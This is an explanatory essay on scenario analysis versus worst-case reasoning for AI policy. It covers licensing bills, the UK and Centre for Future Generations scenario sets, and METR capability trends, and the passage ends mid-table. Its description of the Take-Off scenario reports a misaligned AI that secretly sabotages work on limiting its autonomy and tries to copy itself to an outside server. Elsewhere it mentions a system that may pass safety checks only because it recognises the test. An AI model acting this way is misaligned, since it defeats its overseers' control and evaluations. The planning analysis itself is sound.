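# Scenario Analysis and Worst-Case Reasoning about Advanced AI

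## What is the disagreement about?

Scenario analysis and worst-case reasoning are two methods for making decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing where the technology will lead. People who use scenario analysis describe several futures that could develop from present conditions and check how well a decision would work in each. People who use worst-case reasoning judge the decision by the worst outcome it could lead to, and usually work backwards from that outcome to find what would prevent it. Military and corporate planners used both methods long before anyone applied them to AI.

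They differ, for example, on whether a government should license the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A bill in the United States, the Ban Superintelligence Act, takes its name from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As Wilkins reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026), the bill would in effect require developers to get a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before they work on "advanced" AI. The head of that department would decide what counts as advanced and could move the threshold as the technology changes. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison.

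Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a much narrower bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the emerging rules, notes that by late November 2026 Congress had enacted none of the federal proposals for compulsory audits, pre-deployment evaluations or shutdown powers.

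### Two ways to approach a licence

An analyst who starts from catastrophe looks first for harm that nobody could repair. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, argues from this kind of harm. When a chemical plant explodes, victims can turn to liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds, which all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could do that after an existential catastrophe, so the article argues that the law has to act beforehand, through licences, independent tests and a power to halt the work.

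The article cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". The point about compensation would still hold if the chance were 5 percent. But the argument does need some reason to think that the catastrophe is a real possibility and that a licence would make it less likely.

An analyst who maps plausible futures would test the same licence in several of them. If progress slows and AI spreads through the economy at an ordinary pace, the licence mainly protects the few firms that can afford one. If progress continues, but foreign developers and groups that publish their models for anyone to download stay close behind, the licence provides a little time. If AI systems start to slip out of their developers' control, a government without licensing powers would badly regret not having them.

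Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, have emphasized the first two of these possibilities most. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class licensing as nonproliferation, meaning policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They concede that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence. But if AI turns out to resemble electricity or the internet, they expect nonproliferation to concentrate the market and leave many users dependent on the same few models. They prefer resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks and limit the damage when harm occurs. They also acknowledge that one of their own resilience measures, the open release of models, would make a superintelligence harder to control. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes the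 same trade-off as one between control and distribution, in which a measure that prevents one bad future can contribute to another.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 sequel for the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimates that openly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. It also describes "extraordinary" interventions, which need stronger justification, as those that restrict people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden parties who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government. A licensing statute would plainly meet the first two conditions but not obviously the third, since Congress would have passed it.

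The worst-case analyst asks whether the bill leaves open a route to disaster, while the scenario analyst asks in which futures the country would regret having passed it. They can still reach the same answer. The scenario analyst could well support a licensing requirement that takes effect only when models reach some dangerous capability, and the worst-case analyst could oppose licensing altogether if the catastrophe they have in mind is a government or company with a monopoly on powerful AI.

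### Forecasts, scenarios, worst cases and end states

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that someone can later score. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982. It shrank by 1.8 percent. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, uses this case to explain why forecasts are dangerous. Forecasters mostly assume that the future will resemble the present. People come to trust them because they are right in stable years, but they miss the turning points, when a good forecast would be most useful.

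A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, not a prediction. Planners can't score it as they would a growth forecast, so they apply other tests, which *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects. The events must be possible, though they need not be likely. They must also be consistent with one another, bear on the decision at hand and challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set must differ in structure rather than be variations on one base case. A scenario would fail the consistency test if an oil embargo stayed in force after the cartel behind it had split, or if a government strictly controlled who may use frontier models while the licensed firms posted them online for anyone to download.

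Scenario writers who don't claim that their scenarios are likely are hard to prove wrong. If the future looks nothing like any of the scenarios, the writers can fairly reply that the scenarios were never predictions. The value of a set of scenarios therefore has to come from the decisions it improves.

A worst case is the most severe outcome someone is willing to consider, and most of the argument is about which outcomes to consider. The worst case might be a week without electricity for an official planning next year's cyber defences, while for the researchers who worry most about AI it is human extinction.

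An end state is the condition in which a process finishes, such as a world dominated by an uncontrolled superintelligence. An end-state argument is a claim that a certain final outcome is likely whatever path leads to it. Someone can call extinction a worst case, meaning that it ranks below other outcomes, and also argue for it as an end state, meaning that events tend towards it. Scenario writers must give readers a sequence of events, but people who argue from an end state think the sequence matters much less.

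An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human help. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning. One common definition is a single system that can perform all economically valuable tasks. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines a more demanding version, "strong AGI", as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do nearly everything they do faster and more cheaply. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive often mean different things by the term.

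### Possible, plausible, probable, preferred

Futures researchers sort ideas about the future by the kind of judgement people make about them. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) gives the version that many planners use. Possible futures might happen, perhaps using knowledge that nobody has yet; Voros's example is the warp drive. Plausible futures could happen given our present understanding of physics and society. Probable futures are likely to happen, and people usually identify them from current trends. Everything probable is also plausible, and everything plausible is also possible. Preferred futures are the ones somebody thinks ought to happen, and they can belong to any of these three classes.

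Voros adds a wider class outside the possible, the "preposterous", for ideas that people refuse to entertain. He needs it because the classes reflect people's current judgements, which can change. Landing on the Moon was once considered preposterous, and the idea passed through most of the classes before it happened in 1969.

This matters for AI because experts disagree about which class superintelligence belongs in. Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, as incoherent, which puts it near the preposterous. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on AI 2027, a detailed storyline of very rapid progress, consider it probable. A scenario exercise covers a plausible range, meaning the outcomes that remain after its participants discard those they judge incoherent or out of reach by a given date. Participants therefore still have to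 argue about which outcomes belong in the range. If everyone in a licensing study shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view, they will discard every future with a superintelligence, and the licence will look like a burden with no benefit.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

A car insurer deals in risk. It cannot tell which drivers will crash next year, but it can set prices using records of many past drivers. A poker player also deals in risk, because the make-up of the deck fixes the odds. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes, or even on which outcomes are possible.

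Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe is a case of deep uncertainty because forecasters have neither a set of similar past events to count, as insurers do, nor a precise model to calculate from, as poker players do. Convergence Analysis, whose researchers worry much more about existential risk, reaches the same conclusion. Transformative AI has never arrived before, so nobody can estimate how often humanity survives it by counting past cases.

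The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) goes further, saying in its introduction that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That seems too strong. Evidence about whether models resist shutdown, or how fast firms hand work to agents, does change which futures look plausible, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather much more of it. But no evidence likely to arrive before Congress votes on licensing will let legislators calculate the odds as an insurer would. They need some way of choosing without agreed odds, and scenario analysis and worst-case reasoning are both attempts to provide one.

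### Kahn's wars and Wack's oil

Both methods go back to Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) treated nuclear strategy as an application of game theory and promoted deterrence, including the ability to strike back after an attack. INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND* recounts that he had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute by the time he published *Thinking About the Unthinkable* in 1962. His scenarios worked out worst cases as sequences of events, tracing how a crisis might lead to war, how a small war might grow, and how the fighting might end.

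Critics told Kahn that only a paranoid could dream up such plots. He replied in the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* that planners are responsible for considering the many unpleasant ways things can go wrong, and that these are common in the real world. He also warned against considering only the most plausible or probable cases, because events that would have seemed implausible beforehand happen regularly. Kahn used scenarios to think concretely about catastrophe, and spelling out the steps showed where somebody could still choose differently.

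*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces how corporations took up the technique from the late 1960s. The best-known case is the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack, who knew Kahn's work, began with an experiment at the French subsidiary. He combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four scenarios. These did little to help managers decide, since anyone could see that gas might be scarce or plentiful, but they helped the planners understand the situation better and ask better questions.

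So the planners studied what each group of actors wanted. Iran's reserves would start to run down, so it had a reason to raise prices. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had a reason to leave oil in the ground. In September 1972 Wack's team showed Shell's top management two families of scenarios. In one, the oil supply was disrupted. In the other, built to challenge the managers' optimism, it stayed sufficient. One of the optimistic stories needed three miracles. First, exploration would have to succeed in every oil province. Shell's staff gave each province about a 30 percent chance; if there were only three provinces and their outcomes were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be under 3 percent. Second, producer countries would have to willingly run down their reserves to suit consumers. Third, there would have to be no wars, accidents or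 jumps in demand, because the system would have no spare capacity to absorb them.

Shell's planners foresaw the disruption but expected it in 1975, and it came in the autumn of 1973. Wack admits that the scenarios had changed little at first, with no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acting on them. He concluded that his real aim was to change how managers saw the world. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise holds that scenario planning at Shell was never really about prediction.

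Shell's story is the standard example used to promote scenarios, but it should be treated with some caution. It is one company's success, told by the man who ran the exercise. It is also less purely a case of range-mapping than its reputation suggests. By 1973 Wack's team had decided that a sharp rise in prices was coming whatever else happened. They had demoted the alternatives to "phantom" scenarios, kept mainly to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that came late. That is very close to an end-state argument. It worked because the planners could point to reserves, revenues and import figures that favored a price rise on every path. It is fair to ask whether people who argue this way about superintelligence can offer comparable evidence.

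### Three disputes that people run together

In public argument, people tend to assume that anyone who prefers scenario analysis is sceptical about AI, and that anyone who prefers worst-case reasoning believes superintelligence is near. This confuses separate disputes about how fast AI will advance, how severe the harm could be, and which method to use in analysing it.

One dispute is over how fast AI will advance and spread. In a joint essay for Asterisk in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, while their co-authors Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Both sides agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should check them, and that nobody should give current AI systems control of critical infrastructure,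 but their list of shared positions did not include licensing.

One dispute is about how severe the harm could be. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from a misaligned system a "speculative" risk and give far more weight to inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that nobody is entitled to set up a category of speculative risks and then give the whole category low priority. A person could take either side regardless of when they expect advanced AI to arrive, because slow progress can still end in disaster.

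The dispute about method, between scenario analysis and worst-case reasoning, is over how much weight to give a single terrible future against all the others when nobody can say how likely any of them is. People's views on how soon harm could come and how severe it would be tend to influence their answer. Someone who expects an irreversible disaster within three years is likely to have little patience with an exercise that gives equal space to four milder futures, though many people don't follow this pattern.

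Some groups that worry about advanced AI use scenarios themselves. Kokotajlo's group put its warning in the form of a scenario, with dates and decisions that readers can dispute. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning because it fears existential catastrophe and doesn't trust the forecasts. Its researchers would test each strategy across several futures, looking at both "threat models", the ways catastrophe could happen, and "theories of victory", the ways humanity could avoid it.

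Sceptics also argue from worst cases when the subject is government power or corporate monopoly. Narayanan and Kapoor do this in much of their case against licensing. They warn that officials who begin with licences may end up controlling which research people can publish. They also warn that a country relying on nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, which one breakthrough in cheap training could breach, and that the damage would be worse because nobody had prepared for it. They attach no probability to either warning. They ask legislators to judge licensing by the worst it could lead to, and advocates of licensing ask them to judge the lack of it in the same way.

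## How are scenarios for advanced AI built?

In his French experiment at Shell, Wack combined two uncertainties to produce four scenarios, few enough to describe individually. AI involves many more important unknowns, and each one multiplies the number of combinations. The UK government and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, have both handled this with general morphological analysis, a method of listing every combination of several factors and then removing those that make no sense.

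Analysts choose a set of factors and list the values each could take. They then compare the values two at a time, looking for pairs that could not occur together. When they find one, they delete every combination that contains it. This saves work because they can spot a conflict between two values without imagining the whole scenario.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science used the method in 2023, working quickly to have scenarios ready for the AI Safety Summit that November. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the steps. With help from experts, staff listed 27 open questions about AI and grouped them into five critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown. These were how capable AI would become, who would control access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far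 countries would cooperate. For each uncertainty, staff wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030 that they considered plausible. On access, for instance, big technology companies own most systems in one outcome, while start-ups and open-source developers flourish in the other.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations and 40 pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties to check for coherence. Each pair appears in eight combinations, so ruling out one incoherent pair eliminates a quarter of them. The checks left 13 combinations, and experts then voted to help choose the final five.

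The office wanted the vote to produce scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", so the five chosen are not necessarily the most plausible of the 13. The experts' views on coherence make this clear. They thought high capability fitted best with tightly controlled access, weak safety and poor international cooperation. In their view, big firms with the most computing power would reach high capability first, safety rules would lag, and governments might start to race. They expected low capability to go with open access, because smaller developers would have time to catch up.

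Yet four of the five scenarios contain at least one pairing that goes against the experts' expectations. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers release highly capable systems. In AI Disrupts the Workforce and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, capable AI scores well on safety. In AI Disappoints, progress is slow but access is still tightly controlled. Only AI "Wild West" fits all the expected pairings. These pairings were evidently tendencies rather than strict rules, and a vote for variety is likely to favour exceptions.

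### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios in June 2026. It kept the five earlier uncertainties, renaming some, and made labour displacement a sixth because the old measure of use had combined how widely people use AI with how AI affects their jobs. It scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which in principle allows 15,625 combinations. The office appears to have revised its 2023 scenarios instead of sifting through all of these. It rewrote every story, merged two and added a new one.

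The five scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If it continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If it accelerates sharply, AI outperforms experts at nearly all of them.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
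|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high security score means that AI systems mostly behave as intended and misuse is limited. A high distribution score means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

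The scenarios Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score. In Slow Burn, legal worries and public opposition hold back adoption, and defences against misuse mostly keep up. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download come close to the best closed ones. Firms adapt them cheaply, but so do criminals and hostile states, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same capability score. In both, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most work, new jobs appear and overall unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the systems that most users depend on, British unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. These two scenarios are the best argument for building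 a range of scenarios from several uncertainties. An analyst who tracked only capability would treat them as one future, but an employment minister would need very different plans for each.

The scores are less exact than they look in a table. A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than that of 2026, and in Slow Burn such AI writes nearly all code. An adoption score of 1 still means widespread use. The scale therefore cannot represent a future in which AI stops improving or people largely stop using it. The office also gives two different scores for access in Slow Burn, 3 in the scenario and 2 in its appendix on what changed since 2023.

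### Checking one pair by hand

Could very low capability (1 on the 2026 scale) occur together with very high labour displacement (5)? At capability 1, AI handles well-scoped digital tasks about as well as a competent human assistant, but struggles with long, open-ended work and still needs occasional human help. At displacement 5, AI mainly replaces workers, in large numbers, and few new roles appear.

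AI of this quality looks incompatible with a score of 5 for displacement. To reach 5, AI would have to replace people across most office work, including the people who currently check its output and handle the tasks it fails at. Firms that dismissed them would soon have to hire many of them back. Firms could use this AI to dismiss many junior programmers, accountants and customer service staff, but Open Frontier describes that and gets only a 3. An analyst would therefore delete the pair and the 625 combinations that contain it.

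Capability 1 with displacement 4 is harder to judge. One analyst might keep it because managers can overestimate AI, cut too many jobs, and could fail to correct the mistake before 2030. Another might delete it because skilled people would still be better than AI at most valuable work. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice determines whether another 625 combinations are kept.

The opposite corner, very high capability with very low displacement, should pass the check, because laws, customs or a shortage of computing power could keep people in their jobs even if AI could do the work. The Government Office for Science lists as a limitation that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will lead to more adoption. In its 2026 set, no scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score below 4. The 2023 set did include such a future, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which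 scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use, but the office later merged it into Take-Off, where adoption is high. The 2026 set therefore lacks a scenario for readers who think, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that even capable systems will spread slowly.

### What the office leaves out

The office does not estimate likelihoods in the 2026 set, and it leaves out any response by the UK government. If the scenarios already contained new British laws, officials could not use them to see what a new law would change.

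Every scenario is slightly artificial because it assumes the government does nothing. The Government Office for Science said of its 2023 set that it would be implausible to imagine this continuing until 2030, so by its own account none of the scenarios is quite plausible as written. This does little harm if officials remember the assumption. An official who forgets it could mistake the Transformation Economy scenario for a prediction of mass unemployment, when it describes what might happen if ministers did nothing as unemployment rose.

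The rule also proved hard to keep. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance agree on international safety standards for the most capable AI. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, so the most favourable of the five scenarios seems to depend on a British policy. This scenario would not easily help an official judge whether Britain should join such an agreement, because it already includes the agreement's benefits.

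### Good futures and very bad ones

In 2023 the office deliberately left largely benign futures out of its scenarios. Most of the experts it consulted thought AI would turn out well only if governments acted, and the scenarios did not include government action. The office described the possible benefits of AI separately, in a vision of a positive future that it said was not implausible.

Using only troubled futures was a defensible choice for a set meant to expose weak policies, but it favours intervention. If an official had tested a strict licensing law against the five 2023 scenarios, the law would have had something to prevent in four of them, because AI is powerful enough or misused widely enough. Only AI Disappoints would have shown much of the harm of restricting a technology that did not need it. The office added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give a more balanced picture of risks and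 opportunities.

The other end of the range also changed. In 2023 the office treated superintelligence as a "wildcard", a radical outcome that it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. Officials could use it as a shock to test their plans. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" went only part of the way toward superintelligence. In this scenario, a company releases a system that it calls AGI. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it is behaving well only because it recognises the test. Some experts thought even this was implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for.

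In Take-Off, AI speeds up its own development, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. During training, the leading system has acquired the goals of resisting human control and gaining influence, without its developers knowing. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix appears to work. Because the United States is racing China, officials dismiss the warnings and give the system control over critical services. The office adds that in the most extreme case the threat could become existential after 2030.

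An official British range of plausible futures therefore now includes the kind of misalignment that Narayanan and Kapoor class as speculative. British officials who follow the guidance to test a policy against all five scenarios now have to consider that possibility. Its inclusion doesn't show that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, because the office did not assign a probability to Take-Off, and a planning exercise can reasonably include unlikely futures.

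Unlike an end-state argument, Take-Off gives readers particular steps to dispute. A reader could object, for example, that people might have acted differently when the memo leaked or when officials decided to hand over critical systems.

My main doubt is about the office's decision to make Take-Off the only future with very capable AI. The scenario combines the highest possible score for capability with the lowest for both security and cooperation. The 2023 set had two futures with top capability, with safety scores of 1 and 4. An official using the 2026 set can no longer examine a world in which AI far surpasses people and still does what its owners want. Such a world could also have serious problems, including the power it would give those owners. If a policy fails in Take-Off, the official also can't tell whether rapid progress, misalignment or the arms race caused the failure.

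### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, using the same general method with different uncertainties. It began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine, trying to choose causally independent ones. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

Two of the questions concern what AI can do: whether it can reliably carry out ordinary office tasks of more than five steps, and whether it can make AI research at least three times faster. Two more concern safety: whether developers know how to align systems that humans can no longer judge accurately, and whether safeguards can prevent large-scale misuse. The other five, about who has the technology and how states behave, cover the American lead over China, whether one developer is at least a year ahead, the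 release of powerful open models, an escalating race between the two governments, and a binding international agreement.

The definitions are much more exact than the British ones. An open model counts as powerful if training it took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Misuse counts as large-scale if it causes more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, or changes election outcomes by more than 3 percent. A reader in 2030 could check most of the answers, which would be far harder with a British score of 3 for security.

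The centre's researchers then deleted pairs and triplets of answers that they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One triplet shows how an assumption can get into such a check. They ruled out a world with a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. These answers contradict each other only if the front-runner is American, since the same company cannot be both more than a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. A Chinese front-runner would fit, because the centre's definition of a narrow lead requires only that the leading American developer be less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, which is also true if it is behind. Deleting the triplet removes 64 combinations, including every one in which a Chinese developer takes a clear lead without an agreement. The British office, by contrast, says that slower progress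 could make China more likely to overtake the United States.

They also ruled out combining an arms race with AI that doesn't greatly speed up research, because they doubted that governments would treat AI as such a high national priority without that speedup. This pair occurs in 128 of the original 512 combinations. The triplet had already removed 16 of those, so this check removes 112 more. In Open Frontier, which comes close to the excluded case, progress has slowed, but the world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres of influence, and cyberattacks by states are escalating.

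The centre's nine questions don't cover job losses, which it considered but treated largely as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. It left out widespread use of AI for a similar reason. Its method therefore cannot separate Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy by their effects on employment, the difference that would matter most to many governments. The British set combines alignment and criminal misuse into a single security score, though a country could easily do well on one and badly on the other.

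Neither organisation includes a future with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. The Centre for Future Generations says it left this future out to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because misuse matters more for policy, not because such a future is unlikely. In the British sets, the three scenarios with the most open access all score 1 or 2 for safety or security. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, recommend the open release of models as a source of resilience. If a ministry used these scenarios to compare open release with licensing, the scenario writers would have partly decided the result in advance.

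### How plausible is plausible?

In 2023, the British office defined a plausible scenario as one that the experts it spoke to generally felt could happen. It set no minimum for agreement or likelihood, so a future might qualify because nine experts in ten thought it had a reasonable chance, or because a determined minority thought nobody could rule it out. The disagreement over the Knife's Edge scenario shows that this matters in practice. Critics can fairly object that a different group of experts would have produced a different range of scenarios, and that the word "plausible" makes the result sound more settled than it is.

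Scenario makers want to find the weak points in a policy, and an unlikely scenario can still reveal them, much as engineers learn from testing a bridge under a load it may never carry. The Centre for Future Generations accepts that judgements of plausibility depend on a person's perspective. Its researchers tried to correct for this by challenging each other's assumptions and asking outside experts which futures the team had missed.

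I find this reply convincing for the scenarios included in a set, but much less so for those left out, since people can't use a scenario to find weaknesses if nobody has written it. The makers also judge likelihood when choosing which scenarios to include. The British office gives no probabilities for its scenarios, yet in 2023 it left out superintelligence partly because it was "not likely" by 2030. In 2026 it explained that it had replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn because AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively.

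The missing probabilities also matter when a policy does well in some scenarios and badly in others. Suppose a safety measure gains 10 in Take-Off and loses 1 in each of the other four scenarios. An official who gives all five equal weight gets an average gain of (10 − 4) ÷ 5 = 1.2 and adopts it. If Take-Off has only a 5 percent chance, the measure has an expected loss of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. It breaks even when the chance is about 9 percent. A table with five rows makes it easy to weight the scenarios equally, although the office never tells officials to do so.

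Counting the scenarios with the highest capability score would be even worse. Two of the five had that score in 2023, but only one did in 2026, because the office had merged two overlapping scenarios. An official might wrongly conclude that very advanced AI had become a smaller concern, even though the office said capabilities had advanced dramatically over that period.

Departments can then narrow the range further. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed high capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Its officials reasoned that the important question for the health service was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. They may be right, but without Slow Burn or Open Frontier the department has no scenario for testing a plan that spends heavily on AI that then arrives late.

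## How far do capability trends narrow the range?

Measured trends in AI capability mostly raise the bottom of the range. Systems released in 2026 have already passed the levels at which progress stops in the slowest scenarios. The trends do much less to limit the top of the range, because small differences in how analysts interpret past data lead to very large differences in their projections within two years.

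### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. They then fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to that length, and read off the length at which the chance is 50 percent. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, it follows this formula:

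H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

A horizon that starts at H0 and doubles every d months reaches H0 × 2^(t/d) after t months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives it a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent success. With a doubling time of 7 months, the horizon would double 22 ÷ 7 = 3.14 times in the 22 months to December 2027, reaching 12 × 2^3.14, or about 106 hours.

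| Assumption | Doubling time | Doublings in 22 months | Horizon in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | none | 0 | 12 hours |
| METR's original trend, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.1 | 106 hours |
| Several later estimates | 4 months | 5.5 | 540 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 89 days | 7.5 | 2,200 hours |

For someone working 40 hours a week, 106 hours is less than three weeks of work, 540 hours is about three months, and 2,200 hours is more than a year.

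The 89-day figure comes from METR (2026), which re-estimated the trend on a larger set of tasks. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated a doubling time of about four months; the institute's estimate is for horizons at 80 percent success. The highest projection is about twenty times the one based on a 7-month doubling time, although both use the same formula and the same starting model. Most of that gap comes from which years are used to fit the trend. In METR's January 2026 data, the doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The resulting projections are about 130, 415 and 2,200 hours.

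The doubling times in the table differ by a factor of 2.4, but because the formula puts them in the exponent, the projections move further apart each year. Either window is defensible. The long one contains more models, so a few releases that happen to be unusually strong affect the trend less. The short one reflects how developers have worked since 2024, when they began to train "reasoning" models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and software rewards the ones that succeed.

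That change may also have produced a temporary spurt. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of computing budgets. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, reports figures that fit this argument. Developers had been increasing the computing power for reasoning training about tenfold a year, while total training compute grew only fourfold, so the faster growth must end once reasoning training uses most of the total. If horizons doubled every 89 days until December 2026 and every 7 months after that, they would reach about 420 hours by December 2027.

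### Where the measurement runs out

All of these projections start from a number that METR cannot measure precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so the trend's current position is already uncertain by a factor of more than eleven. METR had raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which helped, but that is still a small sample.

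METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. In May 2026 it listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Starting from Opus 4.6, even the 7-month trend passes 16 hours within three months. By October 2026 the three growth rates in the table imply horizons of about 26, 48 and 80 hours. All three are too long for the present tasks to measure reliably, so METR's measurements cannot show which is right. When Metavert read METR's data file on 6 October, the last logged update was from 8 May. METR did publish figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but said they were not robust.

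A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most employers. At 80 percent, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 70 minutes. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released two months earlier, in December 2025, had horizons of 5.9 hours at 50 percent and 66 minutes at 80 percent. The 50 percent horizon, which is the best-known measure, therefore roughly doubled in two months, while the 80 percent horizon rose by about four minutes. The confidence intervals are wide enough that this difference may be noise. But the 80 percent horizon is the better guide for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, and on the 7-month trend it reaches only about 10 hours by December 2027.

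METR's tasks mostly involve software, and other skills have grown at very different rates. In METR figures cited by Hobbs and colleagues, the horizon for driving without human intervention was 93 minutes and doubled every 20 months, while the horizon for operating an ordinary computer by sight was under 2 minutes but doubled every 4 months. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, also tend to leave out work that is ambiguous, hard to verify or dependent on other people. A 2,200-hour horizon would therefore not mean that AI could do every job that takes a person a year.

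### A steadier index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship since September 2026, scored 167 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). That is a gain of about 16 points a year. An earlier Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before.

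The choice of years affects this projection too, but the effect looks much smaller. At 15 points a year, the index would reach about 186 by December 2027, and at the pace from before April 2024 it would reach about 177.

Much of this steadiness comes from the scale. A straight line on the index and an exponential curve in hours can describe the same progress, just as equal steps in decibels describe repeated multiplications of sound power. It is also unknown what a model that scores 186 could do for a hospital or a hacker. The index is more useful for noticing changes of pace. Up to September 2026, it showed neither a stall nor a clear acceleration beyond the faster pace that began in 2024. Now that METR's tasks are exhausted, the index is probably the best evidence on whether progress has continued.

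### The OECD's four classes

Hobbs and colleagues cover a longer period, to mid-2030, using evidence up to October 2025. They started from a software horizon of 137 minutes, the longest then measured, and a doubling time of 7 months. They changed the rule for each class and also scored nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The table gives the scores for two of the nine.

| Class | Rule | Software horizon, mid-2030 (50% success) | Problem solving | Robotic intelligence |
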